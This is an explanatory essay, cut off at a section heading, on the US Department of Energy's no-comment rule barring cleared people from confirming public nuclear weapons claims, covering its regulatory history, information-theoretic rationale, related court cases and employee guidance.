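# The Department of Energy's No-Comment Policy on Public Nuclear Weapons Information, and What It Means for Testing AI Models

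## What the policy says and whom it binds

The no-comment policy is a rule of the United States Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It applies to people cleared to see secret information about those weapons and the materials in them. When a claim on these subjects appears in public, such as in a newspaper, a thesis or a website, cleared people may not confirm that it is accurate or that it is classified. DOE wrote the policy into a regulation in 1997 and rewrote that regulation in 2018. The policy is now in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 1045.

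Suppose a reporter finds a statement in a published book about how a certain kind of warhead works and asks a physicist at a weapons laboratory whether it is correct. Even if the physicist knows, he is not allowed to answer if he suspects that the statement touches on something secret. He would also have to refuse a student checking a footnote, or an AI company that wants to verify a published claim before using it to grade its chatbot's answers.

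### The categories of secret information

The rule's reach depends on a few legal categories, chiefly Restricted Data (RD). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines RD as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or moved to another category. New information can be RD without any official marking it, a principle usually called "born classified". Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), DOE presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director of its Office of Classification rules on it.

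The category is narrower than it sounds. The Department of Energy's *Information Classification* (1997), the proposal that led to the present regulation, explained that nearly fifty years of declassification had removed nuclear science and much nuclear technology from the category. Secrets remained in five areas: weapon design and use, the production of weapons and their materials, inertial confinement fusion (a branch of fusion research with ties to weapons), military reactors, and isotope separation. Each area included both public and secret facts, and DOE wrote that telling them apart took technical expertise and a classification guide. So an outsider cannot tell whether a claim is classified from its subject alone.

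Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, despite its name. DOE and the Department of Defense have jointly moved it out of RD because it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and ordinary security procedures can protect it. Transclassified foreign nuclear information (TFNI), a label that dates from 2010, covers the nuclear programs of other countries. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence jointly move it out of RD so that intelligence agencies can work with it.

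Ordinary national security information is classified under a presidential order (currently Executive Order 13526), not the Atomic Energy Act. The no-comment rule in part 1045 refers to RD, FRD and TFNI, but not to ordinary national security information.

### The rule in force

The policy is in two short sections, 1045.60 and 1045.65, of the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (text current to 10 August 2026). Section 1045.65 applies to a person with access to RD, FRD or TFNI who sees information in the open literature and thinks it belongs to one of those categories. Under paragraph (a), that person "must not confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy" of the information.

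The policy bars cleared people from confirming or expanding upon the classification status or technical accuracy of public nuclear weapons information. Telling a reporter that a book is right would confirm its accuracy, and supplying a missing detail or a correction would expand upon it. Classification status is whether the information is secret, and technical accuracy is whether it is true. Information can be true without being secret, as with a statement about a reactor that has been public for decades, but a cleared person may not answer one question and decline the other. GEN-16, the bulletin that tells DOE's cleared employees how to apply the policy, defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate classified information or confirm that it is classified or accurate.

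Paragraph (a) covers information that "is" RD, FRD or TFNI and information "suspected to be" so. DOE did not specify whose suspicion counts, but the heading refers to what the cleared person thinks, which suggests that it means the person being asked. A physicist who wrongly suspects that a harmless statement is secret must therefore not comment on it. Nothing in section 1045.65 prevents cleared people from discussing subjects they don't suspect are classified, such as textbook physics or something DOE has openly declassified. DOE's reason for the policy is that a comment can do greater damage than the publication did, by confirming where the information is, that it is classified, or that it is correct.

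Paragraph (b) requires a cleared person who puts possibly classified information from a public source into new "matter" to have the result reviewed for classification. Matter includes paper documents, electronic files and email. An engineer who copies such information from a magazine into a briefing must send the briefing to a reviewer trained in DOE's classification guides, though the magazine's editors had no such duty when they printed the information.

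Under Section 1045.60, an unauthorized disclosure of RD, FRD or TFNI does not automatically declassify it, so information that has been on the internet for ten years may still be legally classified. If a disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible", the director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security will consider declassifying the information. The director cannot declassify FRD alone, because that takes a joint decision with the Department of Defense. The section does not define "authoritative" or "credible", set a deadline, or require the director to announce the decision. A reader who sees a detailed leak go uncorrected for years therefore cannot tell whether anyone ever considered declassifying the information.

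Under another provision of the same regulation, the director of the Office of Classification may classify new information in a subject area that DOE had earlier declassified, but not if the information has already spread widely in the open literature. Wide circulation can therefore stop DOE from classifying information, but it does not undo an existing classification.

### How the text changed

The policy entered the regulation during a campaign for more openness. Hazel O'Leary, then Secretary of Energy, signed the proposal in January 1997, and the Department of Energy (DOE) described its aim there as "open policies openly arrived at". The proposal included section 1045.22, titled "No Comment policy", but the section-by-section analysis went from section 1045.21 to the next subpart without justifying it. DOE issued the final rule on 31 December 1997 and amended the section in November 2006.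 *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), a page from the printed Code of Federal Regulations, shows the amended section. The Department of Energy (2018) then split the section in two in a final rule published that December and effective 22 January 2019.

| | Section 1045.22, after the 2006 amendment | Sections 1045.60 and 1045.65, current text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must keep silent | "Authorized holders" of RD and FRD | A person with access to RD, FRD or TFNI |
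| Information covered | "Classified information" | Information that is, or that someone suspects to be, RD, FRD or TFNI |
| Where it appeared | The "public domain" | The "open literature" |
| Reason stated in the rule | None | A comment can cause greater damage |
| Reuse of public material | No provision | Classification review of the new document |
| Effect of a leak | No automatic declassification | No automatic declassification |
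| Who examines a credible disclosure | Chief Health, Safety and Security Officer | Director, Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security |

The rewrite kept the wording of the prohibition itself but changed "public domain" to "open literature." DOE said the change was for accuracy and consistency with its other policies, but did not say what had been inaccurate. The problem was probably that, in copyright law, a work in the public domain is one that nobody owns. Most newspapers, journals and books are not in the public domain in that sense, so someone reading the old rule literally could have thought it did not apply to them. In DOE's guidance, open literature means any publicly available source, copyrighted or not.

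The extension to suspected information is a larger change, and DOE said less about it. In its notes on section 1045.65, DOE listed the new term, the explanation of possible damage and the review of new documents. It mentioned suspected information only in a phrase about information that "is or may be" RD, FRD or TFNI, and referred readers to its April 2018 proposal for fuller reasons. Under the old wording, a cleared scientist who confirmed a published claim could defend himself by showing that the claim had never been classified. Under the new wording, that defense fails if he suspected when he spoke that the claim was classified.

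The rule became narrower in one respect. The old section covered "classified information", which the regulation defined to include ordinary national security information. Its wording would have applied to a weapons scientist who commented on a leaked military plan with no nuclear content, but the current wording would not. DOE did not list this among its changes, and the practical difference is probably small, since other rules govern that kind of secret.

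DOE's only statement about section 1045.60 was that its content had not changed. That is fair, except for the narrowing just described and the title of the responsible official, which has changed as DOE has reorganized. DOE reported only one relevant public comment on the whole 2018 proposal, and it concerned the deadline for appeals under the Freedom of Information Act.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to attach expiry dates to their energy regulations. To comply, DOE issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published on 29 May 2026 that would have taken effect in July without a second round of review. It would have added section 1045.226, under which every section of part 1045, including the no-comment provisions, would expire on 13 July 2031 unless the Secretary extended them. Most of the affected regulations would have expired after one year, but DOE gave part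 1045 and six others five years because they affect its ability to protect personnel, facilities, materials and information.

The rule never took effect. DOE withdrew it on 9 July after critics objected that regulations could lapse automatically without the promised public consultation, according to a law firm's account, Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The table of contents in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* for 13 July 2026 accordingly ends at section 1045.225. On the day it published the withdrawn rule, DOE also published a proposed-rule version of *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) with identical provisions, which was still pending when the firm wrote. Even if the regulation expired in 2031, the Atomic Energy Act would still make RD secret.

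### Who must keep silent, and who need not

Section 1045.65 binds anyone with access to Restricted Data (RD) or Formerly Restricted Data (FRD), whoever employs them. It covers DOE's own cleared staff, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the weapons. It also covers contractors' employees, which matters because private contractors run the weapons laboratories, and cleared people in other agencies, such as the Department of Defense, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the intelligence services. In 1997 DOE counted more than 50 federal entities with access to RD or FRD, many of which could have contractors and consultants of their own. Each agency must train the people it gives access to and write the regulation's requirements into the relevant contracts.

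Companies can also fall under the rule, though few do. The regulation defines a "person" to include corporations, universities and other institutions, but DOE described the number of private entities with access to RD in 2018 as very small. It mentioned holders of special access permits and firms that work with isotope separation technologies.

It is less certain whether the policy binds retired scientists. Section 1045.65 is written in the present tense, for a person "with access", and does not mention people who used to have it. The Atomic Energy Act still prohibits retired scientists from disclosing RD that they learned on the job.

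Under part 1045, an improper comment may lead to administrative sanctions such as a reprimand, suspension or dismissal. DOE reserves the civil and criminal penalties in that part for conduct that leads to the misclassification of information. A comment that itself revealed RD could also fall under the Act's criminal provisions.

Section 1045.65 does not bind anyone else. Journalists, academics without clearances and most people who build or test AI systems may say in public that a claim about nuclear weapons is right, wrong or dangerous, but they lack the classified record to check it against. Other sections of part 1045 do apply to people without clearances, because the regulation covers anyone who generates information that might be RD. An independent researcher's work could in principle become classified, but only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides so in writing, and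 neither may delegate that decision.

The policy also does not require a newspaper to withdraw an article or a website to take down a page, and people without clearances may go on reading and arguing about the published claim. A refusal to comment is not an endorsement either, because a cleared physicist must give a reporter the same refusal whether the suspect passage in her book is right or badly wrong. The reporter may guess from the refusal that the physicist suspects something, but his suspicion is not a finding and may be mistaken. Any government attempt to stop the book would have to rest on the Atomic Energy Act, not section 1045.65.

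## Why confirming a public claim can disclose a secret

DOE's stated reason for the no-comment policy is that a comment can do more damage than the publication did. The 2014 edition of GEN-16, *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature*, gave this reason in almost the same words. DOE did not explain its reasoning in the bulletin or in the regulation, and it isn't obvious what a physicist could give away by agreeing with a statement that is already in a bookshop.

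Confirming a public claim can disclose a secret because public sources on nuclear weapons contradict one another. Journalists, historians, former officials, students and hobbyists have published many accounts, and a reader without the classified record often cannot tell which is right. Which account is true can therefore remain secret even though all of them are public. Someone who knows can reveal it with a yes or a no, giving the reader a result that took the government years of research and testing.

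### How much a yes or a no gives away

Information theory offers a way to measure how much an answer discloses. One bit is the amount a person learns from an answer when yes and no were equally likely. An answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a less likely answer gives more information. The numbers in the examples below are invented for illustration and do not describe any real claim.

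Suppose five published accounts contradict each other, exactly one is right, and a reader gives each a 20% chance. If an official confirms one, the reader gains log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits of information, and knows which account is right. If the official truthfully denies one, the reader gains only log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.3 bits, because a denial was the more likely answer. Four accounts remain, each with a 25% chance.

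A denial therefore reveals about a seventh as much as a confirmation, but it may still be unsafe because the reader can ask again.

| Answer | Accounts left | Chance of each | Bits gained | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| First denial | 4 | 25% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Second denial | 3 | 33% | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Third denial | 2 | 50% | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| Fourth denial | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 2.32 |

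If exactly one of five public accounts is correct, denying the other four identifies it as surely as confirming it would. Each denial reveals more than the last because fewer accounts remain. An official who never confirmed anything but corrected mistakes would reveal the secret in four answers.

These figures assume that the official knows the truth and tells it. If he is right only nine times in ten, perhaps because he is working from memory, his confirmation raises an account's chance of being true from 20% to about 69%, and the reader gains about 0.8 bits instead of 2.3. The value of an answer therefore depends heavily on who gives it. A weapons designer who says that a passage about warheads looks right gives the reader a great deal of information, but the same remark from a chemistry teacher adds very little. This is a good reason for the rule to bind only people with access.

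DOE worries about comments that confirm where information is or that it is classified, as well as comments that confirm its accuracy. Confirming a location can disclose more than confirming accuracy. If one document in a collection of a thousand contains a secret and the reader doesn't know which, an official who points to it gives the reader about 10 bits of information, even if he doesn't say whether anything in it is correct. The reader no longer has to study the other 999. Confirming that a passage is classified is also indirect evidence that it is accurate, since governments mostly classify true information. It also shows that the government thought the information worth protecting.

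### Why silence has to be uniform

An official who denies false claims and declines to comment on true ones can still disclose secrets once people notice the habit, because they can then take a refusal to comment as confirmation.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 public claims are true, so a claim picked at random has a 20% chance of being true. Officials stay silent on all 200 true claims. They deny 640 (80%) of the 800 false claims and stay silent on the other 160, because nobody got around to answering or because the subject was awkward. Of the 360 claims officials stayed silent on, 200 are true, so a reader who hears "no comment" can raise the probability that a claim is true from 20% to about 56%, even though the officials have confirmed nothing and told no lies.

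The more often officials deny false claims, the more their silence suggests that a claim is true. If they denied every false claim, silence would amount to confirmation. If they denied half, silence would raise the probability that the claim is true to 33%, and if they denied only one in ten, to about 22%. Readers can estimate how often officials deny false claims by checking how they responded to old claims that were later shown to be true or false.

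If officials say nothing about any of the 1,000 claims, a refusal to comment carries no information and the probability stays at 20%. This is the reasoning behind the warning in GEN-16 that selective use of "no comment" may confirm classified information. The drawback in this example is that 640 false claims that officials could have corrected go uncorrected. Some of those might frighten people or mislead policymakers.

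Uniform silence has to cover every question where a mix of answers and refusals would reveal which claims are true, though officials can still discuss other subjects. So they have to stay silent about more than the secret itself. If they commented freely on everything unclassified and refused only when a question touched classified information, their refusals would show where the secret begins. The regulation also covers information that a cleared person only suspects is classified, which helps to obscure that boundary, whatever DOE's motive for including it.

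### Rumor and official word in the courts

American judges have drawn a similar line between rumor and official word, mostly in cases about the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) rather than nuclear weapons. An early and much-quoted case concerned a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA employee, and John Marks. The government first demanded 339 deletions from the manuscript, and the CIA later cut the list to 168, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The trial judge ruled largely against the agency. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), the Fourth Circuit reversed that judge and approved every deletion the agency wanted, according to the CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law*.

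The Fourth Circuit conceded that a reporter may guess that something is so, or quote unnamed sources for it, but called it "quite another thing for one in a position to know of it officially" to say so. It also distinguished strangers, who may republish what others have published, from former intelligence agents, who have signed agreements not to disclose classified information. Marchetti's word still carried weight after he left the CIA because of what he had learned there. The same is true of a retired weapons scientist, whether or not section 1045.65 binds him.

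In *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990), the D.C. Circuit turned the distinction into a test. Alan Fitzgibbon, a historian, was studying the 1956 disappearance in New York of Jesús de Galíndez, a Basque exile. He sued for CIA records under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government documents. Among other things, the CIA withheld the location of one of its stations, which a congressional committee had revealed in a 1975 report. The trial judge ordered the agency to release the location because it was already public.

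The appeals court reversed the trial judge's decision. It explained that an agency loses its right to withhold a fact it has "officially acknowledged" only if the earlier disclosure was at least as specific as the request, matched the information requested, and was official and documented. Fitzgibbon's request did not meet the second condition, because the committee had confirmed a CIA presence in the Dominican Republic in 1960 and 1961, while his documents dated from 1956. The trial judge had thought that a few years made no difference. The appeals judges answered that an agency's activities in a country can change as the politics there change, and that the Director of Central Intelligence, not a court, should assess the harm. They left open whether a congressional committee can acknowledge anything on the executive branch's behalf.

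Later decisions made the test hard to pass. In *Frugone v. CIA*, the D.C. Circuit (1999) ruled that a disclosure by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, did not bind the CIA. According to the D.C. Circuit (2011), the trial judge in *Moore v. CIA* thought that the FBI had no authority to acknowledge anything for the CIA either. These rulings govern when a court can force an agency to hand over a document. But a foreign analyst who hears a fact from a well-placed FBI agent has learned it, regardless of the conversation's legal status. DOE's rule is based on what a listener can learn, so it covers even a remark in a corridor that no judge would treat as an official acknowledgment.

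The Supreme Court addressed this question in *United States v. Zubaydah*. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for Polish prosecutors investigating an alleged secret CIA prison in Poland. Journalists and foreign courts had already placed the prison there. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on national security grounds, and in March 2022 the Court ordered the dismissal of Zubaydah's request. The vote was seven to two, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* (2022). In a passage quoted there, the majority held that government confirmation differs in kind from press speculation because it "leaves virtually no doubt as to the veracity of the information".

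The Court also had to decide whether private contractors could confirm anything on the government's behalf. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the main opinion, concluded that testimony from men with a central role in the events would be "tantamount to a disclosure from the CIA itself", as SCOTUSblog reported. This matters for nuclear weapons because contractors run the weapons laboratories, and listeners would have as much reason to believe a designer at one of them as to believe a federal employee.

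The Supreme Court case *United States v. Zubaydah* supports DOE's reasoning only in part, because it involved a different harm. At oral argument, the government's lawyer, Brian Fletcher, began with foreign intelligence services, which cooperate because they trust the United States to keep the relationship confidential. An official confirmation would break that promise even if everybody already believed the story. A claim about how a warhead works usually involves no such promise. DOE's case therefore has to rest on what a reader would learn from a confirmation, so it is more open to the objection that the reader already knows.

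### Neither confirm nor deny

The best-known form of uniform silence is named after the Hughes *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in a secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The *Los Angeles Times* published a garbled account in February 1975, and the CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded many editors to hold the story until the columnist Jack Anderson broke it that March. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, then requested the CIA's records of its dealings with the press. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, an answer lawyers still call a "Glomar response".

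Telling Phillippi that the records were secret would have confirmed that they existed, and so that the CIA had something to hide about the ship. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the U.S. Court of Appeals accepted that an agency might need to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, but it sent the case back and told the CIA to publicly explain its reasons in as much detail as it could. For this reply to protect anything, an agency must also give it when it has no records, just as officials in the 1,000-claim example must stay silent about false claims.

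The CIA has since used the reply when the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, sought records in a dispute about civil nuclear technology abroad. The U.S. District Court (2021) accepted the reply for every category of record except unsolicited communications from outsiders, and the court accepted it for that category too in a second ruling (U.S. District Court, 2022).

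Judges, too, sometimes decline to confirm public information. Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer, wanted to publish the dates of her service before 2002, which had become widely known after she authorized a member of Congress to publish them. In *Wilson v. CIA* (2009), the Second Circuit rejected her claim that the CIA had officially disclosed the dates, because the disclosure was hers and not the agency's. Although the dates were already public, the judges wrote in a footnote that their own references to any service before 2002 were hypothetical and should not be read as confirming or denying it.

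The United States Navy has applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons since the 1950s. It neither confirms nor denies that a particular ship carries them. If it answered "no" for every ship without nuclear weapons, its refusals to answer would reveal which ships had them. The policy also spares the Navy from giving an answer that might keep a ship out of a foreign port. After President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships in 1991, the Navy began to say openly that, as a general policy, it does not deploy them there. It still won't discuss individual ships, but this silence protects much less than it did during the Cold War, because observers can infer most of what they would want to know about a typical destroyer from the general policy.

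### Where the argument is weak

A confirmation discloses something only if the reader is in doubt. If he is already 99% sure that an account is right, an official's agreement gives him about 0.01 bits of information, less than a hundredth of what it gave in the example with five accounts. Justice Neil Gorsuch made this objection in his dissent in *Zubaydah*. He found nothing to suggest that acknowledging "what the world already knows to be true" would do additional harm, according to Courthouse News. He wrote that dismissing the suit might spare the government some embarrassment, but "we should not pretend it will safeguard any secret," according to Law & Crime. A critic writing in Common Dreams (2022) complained that the ruling had extended the privilege to non-secrets.

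Part of the reply is that outsiders are often less certain than they look. Ten websites that repeat a claim from the same book are one source, and a cleared physicist who sees a claim everywhere may overestimate how confident someone who can't check it should be. General knowledge can also leave particular facts open. In *Fitzgibbon*, the Director of Central Intelligence gave the example of monitoring international telecommunications. Every government knows that others do it, but it still works because nobody knows which channels are being watched. He argued that hiding even the simplest methods "keeps this Nation's adversaries guessing". But this reply applies only where some doubt remains. Confirming a claim that competent people everywhere accept on good evidence does almost no harm of this kind, so the case for silence has to rest on the other two harms or on the need to keep silence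 uniform.

Another weakness is that a state with good laboratories can test a claim for itself, so an American official's answer mainly saves it time. If each of the five rival accounts takes a laboratory a year to test, and it tests them one at a time, it will need 2.8 years on average to find the right one, since four failures would show that the fifth account is right. One denial from an official at the start cuts the average to 2.25 years, and a confirmation cuts it to zero. A rich state could run all the tests at once, and an answer would then save it money instead of years.

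Weaker actors gain more from an official's answer because they cannot check claims themselves. A group with no laboratory can only compare what it reads, and an insider's word may be its only way to choose between accounts. But a group too weak to test a claim may also be too weak to use it. An official's answer probably matters most to those in between, such as a government with some trained scientists, a small budget and a reason to avoid conspicuous experiments.

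Information can also lose its value with age. In a passage quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, Gorsuch also wrote that a former secret may be "old news" after enough years. Fitzgibbon had made a similar argument in 1990 about documents that were then more than thirty years old, but the D.C. Circuit refused to make judges weigh the passage of time. It reasoned that intelligence sources may still be in danger decades later, and that future sources will not come forward if they expect a court to name them eventually. Both reasons concern intelligence sources and have little to do with technical data.

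Whether nuclear weapons information loses its sensitivity over time depends on what kind of information it is. Facts about what the United States was doing in a given year, such as where it kept weapons or how many it had, do become less sensitive, but physical facts do not. A method that American designers abandoned long ago as crude may be just what a beginner needs. Under the eCFR text of the regulation, DOE must review its classification guides at least once every five years and declassify topics that no longer meet the standard. Until a review reaches such a topic, cleared people continue to keep silent about information that no longer needs protection.

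The broadest reply is that small confirmations add up. The D.C. Circuit had accepted this argument before *Fitzgibbon* and repeated it there, comparing each item of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, which may help someone fit other pieces even if it is unimportant alone. Suppose a full description of something depends on ten independent yes-or-no facts, so that 1,024 descriptions are possible. An official who answers one question leaves 512, and may reasonably feel that he has done no harm. But if ten officials in different offices each answer a different question, the person asking has the whole description. None of the ten could have foreseen this, which is a strong reason to give cleared people a flat rule instead of asking each of them to judge whether an answer is safe.

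The problem with the jigsaw argument is that it can justify silence about trivial facts as easily as grave ones, because almost any fact is a piece of some puzzle. Only someone who knows the whole picture can tell how much a piece matters, and only the agency that wants to withhold the piece has that knowledge. An outsider who suspects the agency of using the argument to hide something merely embarrassing can't show it. In *Fitzgibbon*, the judges didn't try to find out for themselves because they thought officials were better placed to decide.

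## What a cleared employee may and may not do

The no-comment rule leaves cleared employees with practical questions, because they still have to read the news, cite sources, email colleagues and talk to reporters. DOE answers most of these questions in *Classification Bulletin GEN-16*. It issued the current edition, Revision 2, on 23 September 2014.

An employee who applies the bulletin has to check whether the source carries a classification marking, whether the subject is classified, and whether the person she is dealing with is authorized to know the classified information. She also has to consider whether her next step would lead that person to such information or confirm it. What she may say or write depends on the subject, the listener and the likely effect, while the markings mainly determine how she may handle a document.

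UCOR, a DOE contractor, defines a "classified subject area" in *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed* as any area for which someone has written classification guidance. Such an area can contain a lot of unclassified information.

### What counts as a comment

The first GEN-16, which DOE wrote in 1986, did not clearly define a comment, and this became a problem as employees began using the internet. The Department of Energy's *CommuniQué* (2005), a newsletter for classification staff, described sites where clipping services automatically emailed newspaper articles to employees. It was unclear whether emailing an article that turned out to contain classified information counted as a comment, and DOE might have to spend heavily on cleaning the computers that had received it. Footnotes and visits to public websites raised similar questions. DOE revised GEN-16 in August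 2011 and again in 2014.

Under Revision 2, any activity that points an unauthorized person to classified information or confirms it is a comment. Choosing which articles go into a folder or making a pencil mark can therefore be a comment.

In an October training briefing, the Department of Energy (2014) gave examples of what counts as a comment. Suppose the third paragraph of a public web page contains a secret, but nothing on the page is marked as classified. An employee may email the link to someone within DOE with the note "FYI". Writing "Check out paragraph 3" counts as a comment because it tells the recipient where to look. Writing "Can you believe someone spilled this information?" also counts because it confirms that the page contains a secret, even though it doesn't say where.

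Criticizing published information counts as commenting on it, just as praising it does. The briefing's examples of what not to say include "I hope terrorists read that article, because the design was a joke." The speaker means to reassure, but she has told her listener that a published design would not work. Under the bulletin, a comment also counts even if nobody learns anything from it. An employee who writes notes on the accuracy of technical details in the margins of her own copy of a book has commented, even if she never shows the book to anyone.

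DOE's training materials differ on who counts as authorized. The briefing requires both a clearance and a need to know the information, so an engineer could break the rule by talking to a cleared colleague from an unrelated program. *DOE Gen-16 Rev 2 “No Comment” Policy* (Chavez, 2020), a training presentation for Sandia National Laboratories, requires only a clearance. Under either definition, sharing an employer or an office does not make someone authorized.

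### Marked and unmarked documents

Most of the bulletin's detailed rules depend on whether a document carries classification markings.

| Act | Marked as classified, current status unclear | Unmarked, but contains classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Allowed if inadvertent | Allowed |
| Printing | Only on a printer whose memory clears when it is turned off | Allowed |
| Saving | Not on an unclassified system | Allowed |
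| Emailing the document or a link | Not allowed | Allowed, without a note that points to the secret or vouches for it |
| Collecting | Not addressed | Allowed, unless the collection is limited to sources that contain secrets |
| Citing | Not addressed | Allowed for well-known, mostly unclassified sources, if the reference does not point to the secret |
| Annotating | Not addressed | Not allowed if the note shows that something is classified or accurate |

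The government can also issue special instructions after a particular leak, and these can forbid employees even to read the material.

The policy has a seemingly backward result. An employee may email a blog post that contains a real secret, but not a 1950s memorandum that the National Archives released with its old "Secret" stamp intact. DOE knows that such stamps mislead, and the memorandum that introduced Revision 2 gives Archives releases as its example. But only the agency that produced a document can say whether it is still classified, and until it does, the employee must treat the document as classified. A similar rule for unmarked pages would be hard to follow, because employees would have to search every news article for secrets before forwarding it. Their choices about which articles to forward would then reveal which ones contained secrets.

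DOE also tried to limit the computer cleanup that had worried it in 2005. If an employee comes across a marked document online and doesn't save it, forward it or print it on the wrong kind of printer, nobody needs to clean her computer. According to the memorandum, cleaning it may be counterproductive because it could draw attention to the document.

The restriction on collecting applies to how an employee selects sources. She may gather published material on uranium centrifuges, including items that contain secrets, because any informed outsider could gather the same material. But a folder of only the items that contain secrets would reveal which ones they are. Summaries are harder to judge, and the briefing recommends having them reviewed. It allows an employee to post a link to a nuclear article on Facebook without remarks, but suggests turning off replies because other people might add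 the classified association.

Annotating a public document, even with a few ticks in the margin, can make that copy classified. If an employee's notes show that a passage is classified or accurate, a derivative classifier (someone trained to apply DOE's classification guides) must review the annotated copy, and it must be marked and protected accordingly.

### Answering questions in public

Some employees have to speak to outsiders as part of their job, at press conferences, at town hall meetings, or in talks with outside experts. GEN-16 lets them comment in a classified subject area if they know that the specific information is unclassified. Sandia's training requires them to be what Chavez calls "knowledgeable and confident". Employees can meet this test if they have discussed similar information with a derivative classifier and learned that it was not classified, or if they have heard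 a classifier discuss the same information at a briefing. Detailed experience in the subject also qualifies if they have already used the information in documents that a classifier found to be unclassified. Having read the information in a newspaper is not enough.

The bulletin warns about selective use of "no comment." In an example from the Department of Energy's briefing, a reporter asks whether there are nuclear weapons in each of three countries. An official who says there are none in the first two and "no comment" about the third has answered the question. The briefing recommends acknowledging that the weapons are or have been in a number of countries, but declining to discuss where.

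GEN-16 suggests the standard reply "We do not comment on this type of information." Because the employee refuses every question of that type, the refusal reveals nothing about any particular answer. The bulletin gives yields and stockpile locations as examples of such types. The employee has to decide how broad the type is before the questions start, because a type invented halfway through will look like an evasion. The briefing therefore suggests setting ground rules in advance.

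A cleared employee can find it difficult to tell what she may discuss, because public and secret facts are closely related. Under 10 CFR part 1045, DOE generally presumes that the yield range of a past American nuclear test is unclassified and that the yields of weapons in military use are Restricted Data (RD). A speaker who discusses the ranges of old tests can safely refuse to discuss a weapon's yield only if she refuses for every weapon.

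The briefing recommends that employees answer friends with humor, vagueness or a change of subject. If a friend asks about weapons in a certain country, it suggests saying "I never really thought about it," which is probably untrue of someone who works on nuclear weapons. The formal answer, that DOE does not confirm or deny the presence of weapons in most countries, is stiffer but honest.

### Reports, exceptions and penalties

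An employee who encounters DOE classified information in the open literature must report it. The employee has to identify the information and explain why it might be classified, which would be a comment if it reached an outsider. The briefing therefore prohibits reporting by unsecured phone or ordinary email. DOE only sometimes sends employees an advisory about a serious case, so the absence of one doesn't show that a published claim is harmless.

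GEN-16 makes an exception for cases where DOE may need to discuss documents that contain classified information because of safety, environmental, public health "or other concerns". Only the Department can use the exception, and it handles any official confirmation under its security orders. An engineer can't use it to correct a frightening article because she thinks the public ought to know. Many safety questions don't need the exception, though, because part 1045 prohibits classifying information that bears solely on the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety.

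GEN-16 penalizes employees who intentionally verify to an unauthorized person that information is classified or that classified information is accurate. The penalties range from administrative to criminal, "in accordance with applicable laws". The administrative sanctions in part 1045 don't require intent, so an employee could be reprimanded for a careless remark.

The bulletin's penalty clause is loosely drafted. It covers verifying the classification status of "any information", which, read literally, includes telling a reporter that a fact is unclassified. DOE probably didn't intend this, because the bulletin allows employees to discuss facts they know to be unclassified.

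### Which versions are in force

The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2015) still appears to be in force. Its web page was online in April 2026, but the department has replaced two of the texts that the bulletin cites.

GEN-16 cites DOE's order on classification reviews, Order 475.2A, which the department replaced ten days later with Order 475.2B, *Identifying Classified Information* (2014). DOE's directives website still listed Order 475.2B as "Current" in November 2025 (Nelson-Burns, 2014). The order requires a classification briefing when employees first receive access and every year after that.

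GEN-16 quotes part 1045 as it read before the 2018 rewrite, so DOE employees have to read the bulletin together with the newer rule on suspected information. This probably changed little in practice, because the 2014 briefing already included the advice "When in doubt, don't discuss it." The bulletin also covers ordinary national security information, which the current no-comment rule in part 1045 leaves out, so DOE's own staff must also stay silent about leaked secrets with no nuclear content.

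### A journalist asks about a published figure

Suppose a book gives the yield of a warhead in the current stockpile, and a journalist asks an engineer at a weapons laboratory whether the figure is right. The engineer may own the book and read it. But yields are a classified subject and the journalist is not authorized, so she may not say that the figure is right, too high or close, or that the book should never have printed it.

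Less direct replies can also break the rule. The briefing lists "I thought everyone knew that" as a mistake, because it confirms the claim. The engineer also can't say that DOE is checking the book. Under GEN-16, an employee may not tell an outsider that a document is under classification review, and may give the result only to the person who submitted it. When an uncleared coworker asks whether DOE is holding up a book, the briefing's model answer is "If we were, I certainly couldn't say so."

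The engineer can therefore give only the standard no-comment reply, and should repeat it if the journalist asks whether the refusal means that the figure is classified. Order 475.2B requires the public affairs office to send any document on a classified subject, including a written statement for a journalist, to the site's classification officer before releasing it. DOE has a separate procedure for outsiders who submit a document for formal review, and a phone call to an engineer doesn't start it.

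The answer could be different if the book gave the yield range of a decades-old nuclear test. If the engineer knew that DOE had released the range, she could state it, even if that showed the book was wrong. If the book gave an exact yield within the range, she could confirm the range but not the exact yield.

### A bibliography cites a book with some secrets in it

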